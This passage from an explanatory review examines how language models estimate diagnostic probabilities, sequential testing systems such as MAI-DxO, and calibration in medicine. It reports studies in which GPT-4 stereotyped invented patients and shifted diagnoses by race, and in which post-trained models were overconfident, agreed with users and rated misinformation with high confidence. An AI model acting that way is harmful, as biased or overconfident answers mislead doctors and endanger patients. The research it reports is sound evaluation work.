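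Gao and colleagues also fed the language models' internal numbers into a classifier of the same type. For sepsis, it did nearly as well as the classifier that used the raw measurements. So those numbers contained enough information about the blood results for another program to estimate the risk, but the models didn't use that information when choosing between "A" and "B".

### Testing the probabilities on case reports

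A published case report is a more natural text for a language model to continue than a list of blood results. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) took 392 of these reports, cut each one off before the diagnosis and added the words "The final diagnosis is". They then measured how well a language model predicted various possible endings.

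Their score, conditional perplexity, is the exponential of the average loss per token of the diagnosis. A perplexity of 40 means the model gave the tokens a typical probability of 1 in 40, so a lower score means a more predictable diagnosis. The candidate diagnoses came from lists of ten that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced for the same cases in 2023, and physicians had marked which were correct. A separate small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored the diagnoses.

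Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43.3, and incorrect ones 133.3. The AUC (also called AUROC) was 0.666, meaning that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis would have lower perplexity than a randomly chosen incorrect one about two-thirds of the time. Some of this difference could come from diagnoses that repeat words in the report, but word overlap alone gave an AUC of only 0.570.

Within individual patients' lists, the correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than the average of the incorrect ones 88–91% of the time, but this is an easy test because a few absurd suggestions with very high perplexities raise the average. The correct diagnosis had the lowest perplexity in only 24–25% of lists. Ordering ten diagnoses at random would put the correct one first about 10% of the time, so perplexity carries some information, but a doctor who relied on it would usually start with the wrong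 disease.

GPT-4's own ordering was much better. It put the correct diagnosis first in 214 of the 340 lists that included it, while the perplexity score would have put it first in 82. The two models differ greatly in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but it shows that the answer a system gives can be far more accurate than another model's raw word probabilities for the same case.

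One published example shows how much wording affects the score. For a patient whose pancreatic cancer had spread, "soft tissue metastasis from pancreatic adenocarcinoma" scored 12.2 and "metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma" scored 9.0, although both describe the same disease and physicians accepted both as correct.

In another example, "immune checkpoint inhibitor-associated pneumonitis", a lung inflammation caused by a cancer drug, had a perplexity of 19.0, while "infection" had a perplexity of 30.7. The longer name scores lower because perplexity averages over tokens, and the rest of the phrase is easy to guess after its first words. If the name has eight tokens, its total probability as text is roughly 1 in 17 billion (19 to the eighth power), while that of "infection", if it is one token, is about 1 in 31. Neither perplexity nor total probability measures how likely a patient is to have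 the disease.

Hirosawa and colleagues add that case reports may hint at the diagnosis, because their authors already know it when they write, and that some of the reports may have been in the scoring model's training data.

Both tests used models that are small or well behind current ones. The experiment is hard to repeat on the strongest systems because companies often withhold the full token probabilities of their commercial models, but researchers could run it on today's much better open models. With reasoning models, they would also have to decide which probability to measure. Such a model may reach its answer hundreds of tokens before it writes the name of the disease, so the probability of the name mostly reflects what the model has just written.

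### Race and sex in the training text

A patient's race and sex can legitimately change a base rate, since some diseases are more common in some groups. But how often text links a disease to a group can differ a lot from how often that group has the disease. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial groups and sexes in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. White people were the racial group mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases. For the 15 diseases with good American statistics, Indigenous people often had the highest rate, although the text seldom mentioned them.

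Chen and colleagues then gave open models such as Llama 3 sentences of the form "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by the probability the model assigned to each sentence. They compared these rankings with rankings from real disease statistics, using a correlation from −1 to 1. The median correlation was −0.05, and no model scored above 0.33. Further training, including training on medical text, did not bring the models closer to the statistics. The rankings also changed with the language of the sentence, which doesn't affect how common a disease is in each group. Llama and Mistral models tended to rank women higher in Chinese and men higher in French.

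The comparison has a flaw, at least for race. The real ranking used the rate of disease within each group, P(disease | group), while the test sentences were about who the patients usually are, P(group | disease). If 5% of a group of 200 million people have a disease, and 10% of a group of 4 million, the smaller group has twice the rate, but the larger one has 10 million patients and the smaller 400,000, so the patients usually belong to the larger group. A model that ranked the sentences correctly would have scored poorly. This flaw can't explain the near-zero correlation for men and women, whose numbers are similar. The counts of the training text are also rough, because "white" in "white blood cells" could count as a mention of race.

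Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, tested a model that doctors were starting to use. They asked GPT-4 a thousand times to invent a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black people and in women. It described a Black patient 966 times and a Black woman 810 times. For rheumatoid arthritis, 97% of the patients whose sex it gave were women. In both cases GPT-4 greatly exaggerated a real difference between groups. Asking it to consider how common the disease was in each group had little effect, and asking it to avoid bias made it overrepresent women and Black patients for every disease.

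Zack and colleagues also tested GPT-4's diagnoses. They took 19 teaching cases, changed only the patient's race or sex, and asked GPT-4 to rank the possible diagnoses. In seven cases, the change significantly affected where it ranked the correct one. One case described a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first every time the patient was white, but only 64% of the time for Hispanic men and 64% for Asian men. In most of the other responses for these men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

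Zack and colleagues found that differences like these weren't a sensible use of base rates, because GPT-4 didn't consistently rank the correct disease higher for the groups that get it more often. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) points out that companies rarely disclose their training text, which makes the errors hard to trace to their source.

Later results are mixed. UCLA Health's *Conversational artificial intelligence/large language model can accurately diagnose and triage health conditions* summarises a study in which GPT-4's performance did not vary with the patient's race or ethnicity. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) repeated parts of Zack and colleagues' work with five newer models. All five still invented patients whose races didn't match the real distribution, although the researchers had instructed them to follow it. When the researchers changed the patient's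 race in ten emergency cases, they found no significant effect on how GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 ranked the main diagnoses. They found some significant effects for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, and the most for Grok 3. They ran each version of a case ten times, compared with 25 times in Zack and colleagues' study, so they could have missed small effects.

GPT-4.1 therefore stereotyped the patients it invented, but its diagnoses did not differ detectably by race. Testing which people a model associates with a disease can't replace testing how it handles a particular patient.

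### The argument that more data cannot help

*The Inefficacy of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Healthcare* turns several of these problems into a general argument. It contends that language models are "structurally incapable of converging on correct diagnoses" in realistic settings, however much data they learn from. It starts from an ideal rule that gives the true probability of each disease for a patient's true symptoms, and writes what a model ends up learning as:

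learned rule = true rule + recording error + error from multiple diseases + selection error

Statisticians distinguish errors that shrink as data accumulate from errors that don't, and according to the preprint, all three of these are the second kind. In its hypothetical example of recording error, 80% of patients with heart failure are short of breath, but the records mention it for only 72%. A model trained on a million of these records will estimate 72%. Selection error occurs because some people never enter the records.

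The error from multiple diseases arises because one illness can hide another, as when nerve damage dulls the pain of a second condition. With 100 diseases, a patient could have any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, and no set of records covers them all. (The preprint wrongly says this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰.) But a model doesn't need records of every combination if it has learned how the diseases interact. A doctor who knows that nerve damage dulls pain can apply this to a pair of diseases she has never seen together.

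The argument is sound for a learner that has only hospital records and fits them passively, and the preprint states its assumption that models learn from American records alone. This assumption does not hold for general-purpose models, which also learn from textbooks, guidelines and clinical studies, in which researchers examined patients carefully and checked the diagnoses against a better test. If a textbook says that 80% of patients with heart failure are short of breath, a model can learn that figure even if hospital notes imply a different one. The preprint acknowledges that the medical literature may have given GPT-4o more information about symptoms and diseases than the simulated learner has.

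Current systems differ from that learner in other ways too. Post-training can reward answers that match confirmed diagnoses instead of what a tired doctor wrote, and a deployed system can look up local base rates while answering. Neither guarantees a correction. The models tested in Cross-Care kept their distorted rankings after post-training, and a reward based on hospital records would reintroduce the recording errors.

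The preprint also proves less than its wording suggests. It shows that a gap remains, but not that the gap is large enough to change a diagnosis. In its example, recording shortness of breath in 72% of heart failure patients instead of 80% multiplies the odds of heart failure by 0.9. If nothing else changes, a patient whose true probability is 50% would be estimated at 47%. Ten findings with the same error in the same direction would lower the estimate to 26%, which could well affect treatment. Only measurement can show which case is closer to what happens in practice. Doctors also learn from flawed notes and from the patients who turned up, so if a permanent gap made reliable diagnosis impossible for language models, it would also make it impossible for doctors.

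As evidence, the preprint reports an experiment with GPT-4o on 50 cases from clinics in Bangladesh. The model received a short list of symptoms for each case, and its first answer matched the physician's diagnosis in 62% of cases. When the researchers replaced one symptom with a vague one such as mild fatigue, the model's first answer changed in 34% of cases. When they added a vague symptom without removing any, it changed in 8%.

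The preprint treats these changes as instability, but its records contained fewer than three symptoms on average. A doctor who knows only that a patient has a cough and a fever should often change the diagnosis if fatigue replaces the fever. The low figure for an added symptom suggests that GPT-4o could mostly ignore irrelevant information. The researchers acknowledge that they had no doctors answer the same altered lists. They also compare GPT-4o with ClinicalAssist, a different kind of diagnostic program that was right 94.7% of the time in the original study, but they gave GPT-4o only cases that ClinicalAssist had diagnosed correctly.

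### When the tokens are medical events

Some developers avoid the difference between the probability of words and the probability of disease by using tokens that stand for medical events instead of words. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) introduces Comet, a family of models trained on Cosmos, a pool of patient records from Epic, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals. The models take a patient's history as input, written as a sequence of tokens that may represent a diagnosis, a drug order, a laboratory result or the passage of time, and predict what comes next.

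The training data contained 115 billion events from 8.5 billion visits and other encounters with the health system, or 151 billion tokens. The largest model has a billion parameters, which is small by the standards of language models. To estimate a risk, a user can give the model a patient's history and have it generate many possible futures, using the same operation that a language model uses to produce its next word. If 12 out of 100 futures include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 12%.

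Comet's developers found that larger models trained on more data had a lower loss, and that models with a lower loss scored better on clinical prediction tasks. The link between loss and clinical performance is uncertain for ordinary language models, because they can lower their loss by learning grammar, rhyme or the habits of journal authors. Almost everything Comet can learn to predict, by contrast, happened in a patient's care.

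Event models also avoid some of the distortions of text. A rare disease appears in their data only as often as it is recorded, however interesting it is to write about. Standard codes replace most synonyms, so a disease's probability is less likely to be split between names.

But Comet learns from the kind of data that the non-convergence argument assumes, so the argument applies to it much better than to a general-purpose language model. A diagnosis token records what somebody entered, so a patient whose clot was coded as muscle strain has a muscle strain in the training data. People who stayed at home instead of seeking care are still missing from that data. Delphi-2M, a much smaller model of the same type, learned from data on volunteers in the UK Biobank research project, who tend to be healthier than the British population.

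Unequal treatment also affects what medical records contain. The preprint describes an earlier program, unrelated to Comet, that gave patients risk scores. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because they had received less care and so had lower recorded costs. An event model trained on such records could correctly predict that a Black patient will have fewer tests and prescriptions next year, and a hospital that took this as a sign of good health would make the same mistake.

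## What a diagnostician must do besides rank likely causes

The reply from diagnosis rests on the premise that a differential diagnosis ranks conditions by their probability given the findings. Even if a system got all of those probabilities right, a doctor would still have to work out which disease is producing the symptoms, which diseases are too dangerous to miss, what to ask or test next, and whether a treatment would help. Autzen (2022) points out in *Diagnostic Parsimony* that a doctor can't decide whether to treat a condition or order another test just by knowing that it is more probable than its rival.

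Defenders of language models can accept that diagnosis requires more than ranking likely causes and still argue that a system could do the rest by combining conditional predictions with the patient's values. The difficulty of doing this varies by task.

### Which disease explains the symptoms

An elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. The patient may well have emphysema, a lung disease common among elderly smokers, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. A good doctor would suggest something like angina. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) uses this case to argue that a diagnosis should name the diseases most likely to be causing the symptoms, which may not be the ones the patient is most likely to have.

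Suppose 40 of 100 such patients have emphysema and 35 have angina. Emphysema never causes this kind of pain, while angina is causing it in 30 of the 35. Ranking by P(disease | findings) puts emphysema first, but curing it would relieve nobody's pain, while curing angina would relieve 30 people's. Richens and colleagues turn this into a score called expected disablement, the number of symptoms a doctor should expect to disappear after curing one disease and changing nothing else. For the pain in this group, the score is 0.3 for angina and 0 for emphysema. The score is counterfactual, meaning it depends on what would have happened if something had been different.

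To test the idea, they used a network of probabilities linking hundreds of risk factors, diseases and symptoms. They ranked its diseases in two ways, by probability (the associative ranking) and by a counterfactual score. For test cases, doctors wrote 1,671 vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary patients. Another 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 vignettes and could list as many diseases as they liked. Each ranking method then listed as many diseases as the doctor had, and an answer was correct if it included the true disease.

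The doctors were right 71.4% of the time, the associative ranking 72.5% and the counterfactual ranking 77.3%. When each program could name only one disease, counterfactual ranking was only 2.5% more accurate. So probability alone was usually enough to choose the first disease on the list, and counterfactual ranking helped more with the rest. It helped most with rare diseases. When the correct disease was very rare, counterfactual ranking placed it higher than associative ranking did in about a third of cases.

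All three researchers worked for Babylon Health, the company behind a diagnostic chatbot, although their paper at first declared no competing interests. Richens, Lee and Johri disclosed this and made the data and code public in *Author Correction* (2021). An earlier critique of a Babylon test, *Paper Review* (2018), objected that the program might have had three guesses while the doctors had one. Matching the lengths of the program's and doctors' lists solved that problem, but the patients were still imaginary. A doctor who writes a vignette starts with a disease and gives the patient symptoms it causes, so the correct answer is nearly always a disease that explains the symptoms. This gives a causal ranking an advantage it might not have with real patients.

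It is also hard to know what would have happened to a particular patient without a drug. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes Juanita, who took the drug Lipitor for three years and developed diabetes. In a hypothetical perfect trial, 30 of 100 people on a drug develop diabetes, compared with 12 of 100 not taking it. Perhaps 12 of the 30 would have become diabetic anyway, so the drug caused the other 18 cases, or 60%. Or the drug may have protected 12 people who would otherwise have become diabetic and caused all 30 cases in others. Both accounts fit the trial, so the probability that the drug caused any one of these cases could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

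*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that evidence about the steps between a treatment and an outcome may narrow such a range only modestly. Richens and colleagues get a single number because they assume that a disease never removes a symptom. That assumption is often reasonable, but it fails when, for example, nerve damage dulls the pain of another illness.

Their scores also favour diseases that explain more of the symptoms. Autzen argues that preferring a single diagnosis is only sometimes justified. A patient with signs of pneumonia who coughs up blood might have pneumonia alone, or pneumonia and a tumour in the airway. Pneumonia alone is more likely in a healthy young person, but this is much less clear in an elderly smoker. Two common diseases can also be more likely than one rare disease that explains all the symptoms. If two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of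 patients, about 1% will have both, ten times as many as have a disease that affects 0.1%.

The disease causing a symptom may not be the best thing to treat. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Probability of Root Cause*, give the example of a poor diet that leads to heart disease, which in turn raises blood pressure. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an established measure of causal responsibility never scores the diet above the heart disease. Yet treating the heart disease alone may bring only temporary relief. In another patient with the same diet, heart disease and high blood pressure, the diet may have played no part.

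*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies counterfactuals to language models in a different way. A model changes or removes the findings that support its leading diagnosis, leaves the rest alone and then reassesses the case. This can show which findings the diagnosis depends on, but not which symptoms would go away if a doctor cured the disease.

Richens and colleagues' experiment partly supports the defenders, because one set of predictions produced both rankings. But the network could produce the causal ranking only because it specified which diseases cause which symptoms, as well as which occur together. A language model may be able to name the cause without such a specification, because the diagnosis in a medical note is usually the doctor's explanation of the symptoms. A model that predicts notes well would therefore tend to write "angina"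 for the smoker, but it would also learn doctors' mistakes about causes. According to *Critique of impure reason*, researchers still debate how well medical language models reason about causes without relying on doctors' explanations.

### Which diseases are too dangerous to miss

Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of having a disease, and missing it would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm of ignoring it is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. A test whose expense, discomfort and risk total 5 units is worth ordering if it reliably finds the disease and treatment then prevents the harm. If the probability were below 0.5%, the expected harm would be less than 5 units and the test would not be worthwhile.

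In the MSD Manuals' chest pain example, the initial probability was under 3% for a tear in the wall of the aorta and 30% for chest wall pain. If missing the tear causes 1,000 units of harm and missing chest wall pain causes 1, the expected harm of missing the tear is 20 units even at a probability of 2%, compared with 0.3 for chest wall pain. A correct differential may therefore list an unlikely condition first. DocCheck's article was right that doctors begin with conditions that could kill the patient, and the reply's first premise is wrong if it means that a differential must always rank conditions by probability.

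Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when a probability is high enough to act on. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their formula for a doctor who has no further test to order:

treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + benefit / harm)

The benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much it hurts a patient who doesn't. If the benefit is 90 units and the harm is 10, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%.

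In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first, which creates two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

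Suppose a test has a burden of 2 units and gives the right result for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it. With the same benefit and harm as before, the thresholds are about 4% and 39%. At a probability of 20%, treating everyone gains an average of 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 10 = 10 units per patient. Testing everyone and treating only those who test positive gains an average of 13.4 units, which is 16.2 from treating sick patients, minus 0.8 from treating healthy ones and 2 for the burden of the test.

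Many tests return a number instead of a yes or no, and the best cut-off for calling the number abnormal depends on the pre-test probability. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that ignoring this dependence makes the threshold model recommend too little testing.

Djulbegovic and colleagues identify another problem that arises when the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot may need to decide whether to keep taking a blood thinner. The diagnosis is certain, so the relevant probability is the risk of another clot. If the drug prevents 80% of new clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, and the patient considers a bleed as bad as a clot, the drug is worthwhile when the risk of another clot is above 0.02 / 0.8 = 2.5%. For a patient who considers a bleed three times as bad as a clot,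 the threshold is 7.5%.

All of this involves multiplying probabilities by values, so it fits the defenders' account. But the system must get small probabilities right. In the first example, a model that put the dangerous disease at 0.4% instead of 2% might still rank it in the same place, but the doctor would wrongly skip the test. The system also has to find out what the patient cares about. Bundorf and Polyakova expect doctors to spend more time helping patients work this out as machines get better at prediction.

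### What to ask or test next

The same figures give the value of a test's information, which is how much the result improves the doctor's decision on average, before subtracting the test's cost. At a probability of 20%, it is 15.4 − 10 = 5.4 units. At 50%, it is zero, even though the doctor is as unsure as possible whether the patient has the disease. A positive result would raise the probability to 90%, and a negative result would lower it to 10%, which is exactly the treatment threshold. Treatment is at least as good as the alternative after either result, so the doctor may as well start it without the test.

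Most evaluations of language models supply all the findings at once, so they can't measure whether a model can choose what to ask. To measure this, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The doctor or model being tested sees two or three sentences about the patient, and then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case and reveals only the information requested. If the published case doesn't include a test result, this model invents a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

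The researchers added up the cost of each investigation using American hospital prices, with $300 for each visit at which the doctor or model asked questions. They also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a program that has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and another picks the tests that would best separate them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to poor-value tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

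| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 80% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 82% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels using o3 | 86% | $7,184 |

The physicians were generalists who weren't allowed to look anything up, and they saw only the 56 newest cases, so the fairer comparison is between o3 with and without the orchestrator. With a budget, the orchestrator kept o3's accuracy and cut the cost by more than two-thirds. Nori and colleagues write that o3 alone "seemed to lack a theory of information value", because it ordered reasonable tests for the diagnoses it was considering but didn't choose those that would reduce its uncertainty most for the money.

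In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 pursued an antibiotic as the cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the orchestrator, a question about whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, followed by a blood test that confirmed it, led to the right diagnosis for $795.

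Every patient in these cases had something seriously wrong, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. They also counted the price of each test but not its pain, delay or risk, so a biopsy counted the same as a blood test at the same price, though the two are very different for the patient.

Microsoft published an updated evaluation of its diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO also scored 80% on a separate set of emergency cases, but the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the results depended heavily on the underlying language model and that the orchestrator added little in emergencies. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's recommendations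 with doctors' at a Boston hospital.

*GraphDx* (2026) describes a system in which language models read the case and write the answer, while a separate program uses a map of diseases and findings to score the evidence and plan tests. With three language models, the system raised the share of correct diagnoses from 50–68% to 79–93% and cut the cost of tests by 20–54%.

*CDPR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to order examinations. On average, the model was more accurate and spent less than the systems it was compared with, including groups of models that debated each step. Those groups tended to request extra tests to confirm a suspected diagnosis. On the hardest set of cases, though, a larger model that ordered more tests was right 34% of the time, compared with 30% for the CDPR model. *CDPR* also found that extra training on medical text did not make models better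 at choosing examinations, so a model can have extensive medical knowledge and still choose examinations poorly.

A narrower choice of tests can make a system easier to check. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) uses a fixed set of evidence types. It criticises MAI-DxO for letting the model request anything in its own words, which makes the model's choices harder for doctors to audit. *SCOPE-AD* (2026) only distinguishes between normal ageing, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. After each result, it decides whether another test is worth the money. It spent an average of about $50 per patient and scored 77.7% on a measure that gives the three diagnoses equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

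These systems all finish with one diagnosis, but doctors often see the same patient again. *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI* (Yi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 physicians and found that they relied heavily on earlier visits and trends, and reinterpreted old findings as a patient's condition changed. For a mild symptom, waiting a week and looking again can be the most informative test. A sequential system would have to include waiting among its options and account for the risk that the patient gets worse in the meantime.

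Choosing a test still depends on conditional predictions and values. The system has to predict each possible result, how that result would change the disease probabilities, and what the doctor would then do. It weights the value of each outcome by its probability and subtracts the cost of the test. Nori and colleagues note that sequential systems built decades ago worked this way but, like the Leeds program, needed probabilities that were laborious to collect. Language models can supply rough estimates for almost any disease, but they still have to compare the possible tests before ordering any. With an orchestrator, o3 did this at a much lower testing cost than it did alone.

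### When a prediction changes the treatment

A model can predict accurately and still make care worse if past treatment shaped the records it learned from. Richens and colleagues describe earlier research in which patients admitted to hospital with pneumonia were less likely to die if they had asthma, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A program trained on these patients' records would learn that asthma protects people with pneumonia. If a hospital then gave asthma patients less treatment because they seemed to be at low risk, it would withdraw the care that had kept more of them alive.

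The opposite mistake can be harder to notice. A hypothetical hospital sees 100 patients a year with an unfavourable feature, such as a weak heart. Surgeons operate on half of them, and which half depends only on who is on duty. Of those who have the operation, 60% survive, compared with 10% of those who don't, so 35 of the 100 survive. The hospital also operates on all of the 100 patients it sees without the feature, and 70 survive. A program trained on these records correctly predicts survival rates of 35% and 70% for the two groups.

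The hospital now operates only on patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. Patients with weak hearts no longer get the operation, and 10 of them survive each year instead of 35. By the usual measures, the program has improved. Its AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.81 because more of the patients with low scores now die. If the developers retrain it on the new records, it will predict 10% survival for patients with weak hearts and be perfectly calibrated, and the operation will look even less worthwhile. This is a harmful self-fulfilling prediction, because acting on it causes 25 more deaths a year and produces data that seem to confirm it.

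The hospital's mistake was to use one prediction for a decision that needed two:

P(survival | findings, doctors operate) = 0.60

P(survival | findings, doctors do not operate) = 0.10

Predicting how this patient would fare with and without the operation is a causal question, because each prediction has to describe what would happen if doctors chose that option. Defenders can point out that both are still conditional predictions, and that a system with both would recommend the operation. In the example, ordinary records are enough to make them because only the surgeon's rota determined which patients had the operation. If surgeons had picked the fittest patients, the records would exaggerate its benefit. A system would then need randomised trials, or enough information about how doctors chose patients to correct for the difference in fitness.

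A language model can learn from published trials, but its training text also includes many statements such as "patients with this feature rarely survive", which omit whether anyone tried to treat those patients. A hospital that uses the model's predictions can't rely on AUROC and calibration to catch the resulting errors, since both can look excellent while more patients die. The hospital would have to compare survival between similar patients treated with and without the model's advice.

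## Confidence, consistency and invented facts

A model that names the right disease for 80 patients in 100 is much more useful if the doctor can tell which 80. The wrong answers are usually as fluent as the right ones, so the doctor has to judge by how confident the model is, or by whether it gives the same answer when asked again.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Suppose three systems each diagnose ten patients, get six right, and attach a probability to every diagnosis. Two common measures rate the quality of those probabilities, and a lower score is better on both.

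To find the expected calibration error, researchers group answers with similar confidence. For each group, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. To find the Brier score, they square the difference between each answer's stated probability and its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then average the squares.

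| System | First five patients | Other five patients | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% confident, 3 right | 60% confident, 3 right | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| B | 60% confident, 3 right | 60% confident, 3 right | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 80% confident, 4 right | 40% confident, 2 right | 0 | 0.20 |

System A's gap is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, which averages to 0.15. In its Brier score, a correct answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, while a wrong one adds 0.81. System B is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because it gives every patient the same figure. System C is just as well calibrated and also separates safer answers from riskier ones, so it has a better Brier score than System B but the same calibration error.

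### Where a confidence figure comes from

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter. The measure works less well for open questions, where the probability of one disease may be split among several names. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but it generates "90%" the same way it generates any other text, and the figure may not match its token probabilities. A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers have the same meaning. If seven out of ten answers mean pulmonary embolism, however they are worded, the confidence is 70%.

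*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models are well calibrated without being trained for it, when confidence is measured by how often a model gives the same answer to a repeated question. The paper's explanation resembles Cao and Vempala's proof about long passages. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, then making it less likely on those questions would lower the loss. Pretraining should therefore already have removed the mismatch.

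This works only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. It usually can for a short reply, but if it reasons at length first, the answer depends on where the reasoning leads. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected step-by-step reasoning to break the calibration. They expected the same of post-training with reinforcement learning, because it no longer minimises the pretraining loss. Their tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters supported both predictions. They have proved only part of the explanation, but it fits a pattern other researchers had already noticed.

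### What post-training does to confidence

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published two charts of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints them. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer choices closely matched how often those choices were correct, but they matched less well afterwards.

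*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes this to developers optimising accuracy without measuring calibration. It also describes an effect of the chat format: post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation shows it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers tested post-trained models only in the chat format, so they could not tell how much of the miscalibration came from the format. A doctor who asks a model "how sure are you?" straight after it gives a diagnosis is asking when it is most likely to be overconfident. Presenting the diagnosis as the doctor's own idea might not help, because post-trained models also tend to agree with users.

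Developers can reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* with every answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 90% confidence, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, an average of −0.27. If it states 30%, the average is 0.09. When the stated confidence matches the chance of being right, the average score is the square of that chance, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

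Not every penalty has that property. A logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the model's confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. With this penalty, the same answer given with an honest 30% confidence would earn about −0.31 on average. The model could do better by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which would earn zero.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training on right and wrong answers gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the new reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions not used in training, the error was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward, which also gave slightly higher accuracy.

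So making a model useful doesn't have to make it overconfident. But a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and none of the tests was medical. Calibration also depends heavily on how confidence is measured. When Damani and colleagues asked the untrained base model to state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.53, even though base models tend to be well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by counting their answers.

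### Recent measurements

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that on American medical licensing questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), summing up several studies, concludes that neither the percentages models state nor their token probabilities carry much information about whether a medical answer is right. This is less encouraging than the earlier result, which had suggested that better models would solve the problem.

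*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two open models on exam questions and found both strongly overconfident. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that flattens all the probabilities, removed most of the calibration error. But a model can be well calibrated this way and still resemble System B. Letting the models skip the questions they were least confident about substantially helped only the more accurate one. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports a similar limit for two small models that answered questions about medical images. When a question needed several steps of clinical reasoning, their stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

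Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had three older models answer 2,000 simulated patients' questions about radiology reports and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Among answers with clinically significant misinformation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its confidence at 8 or higher in 61.5% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 93.8% and Grok in all of them.

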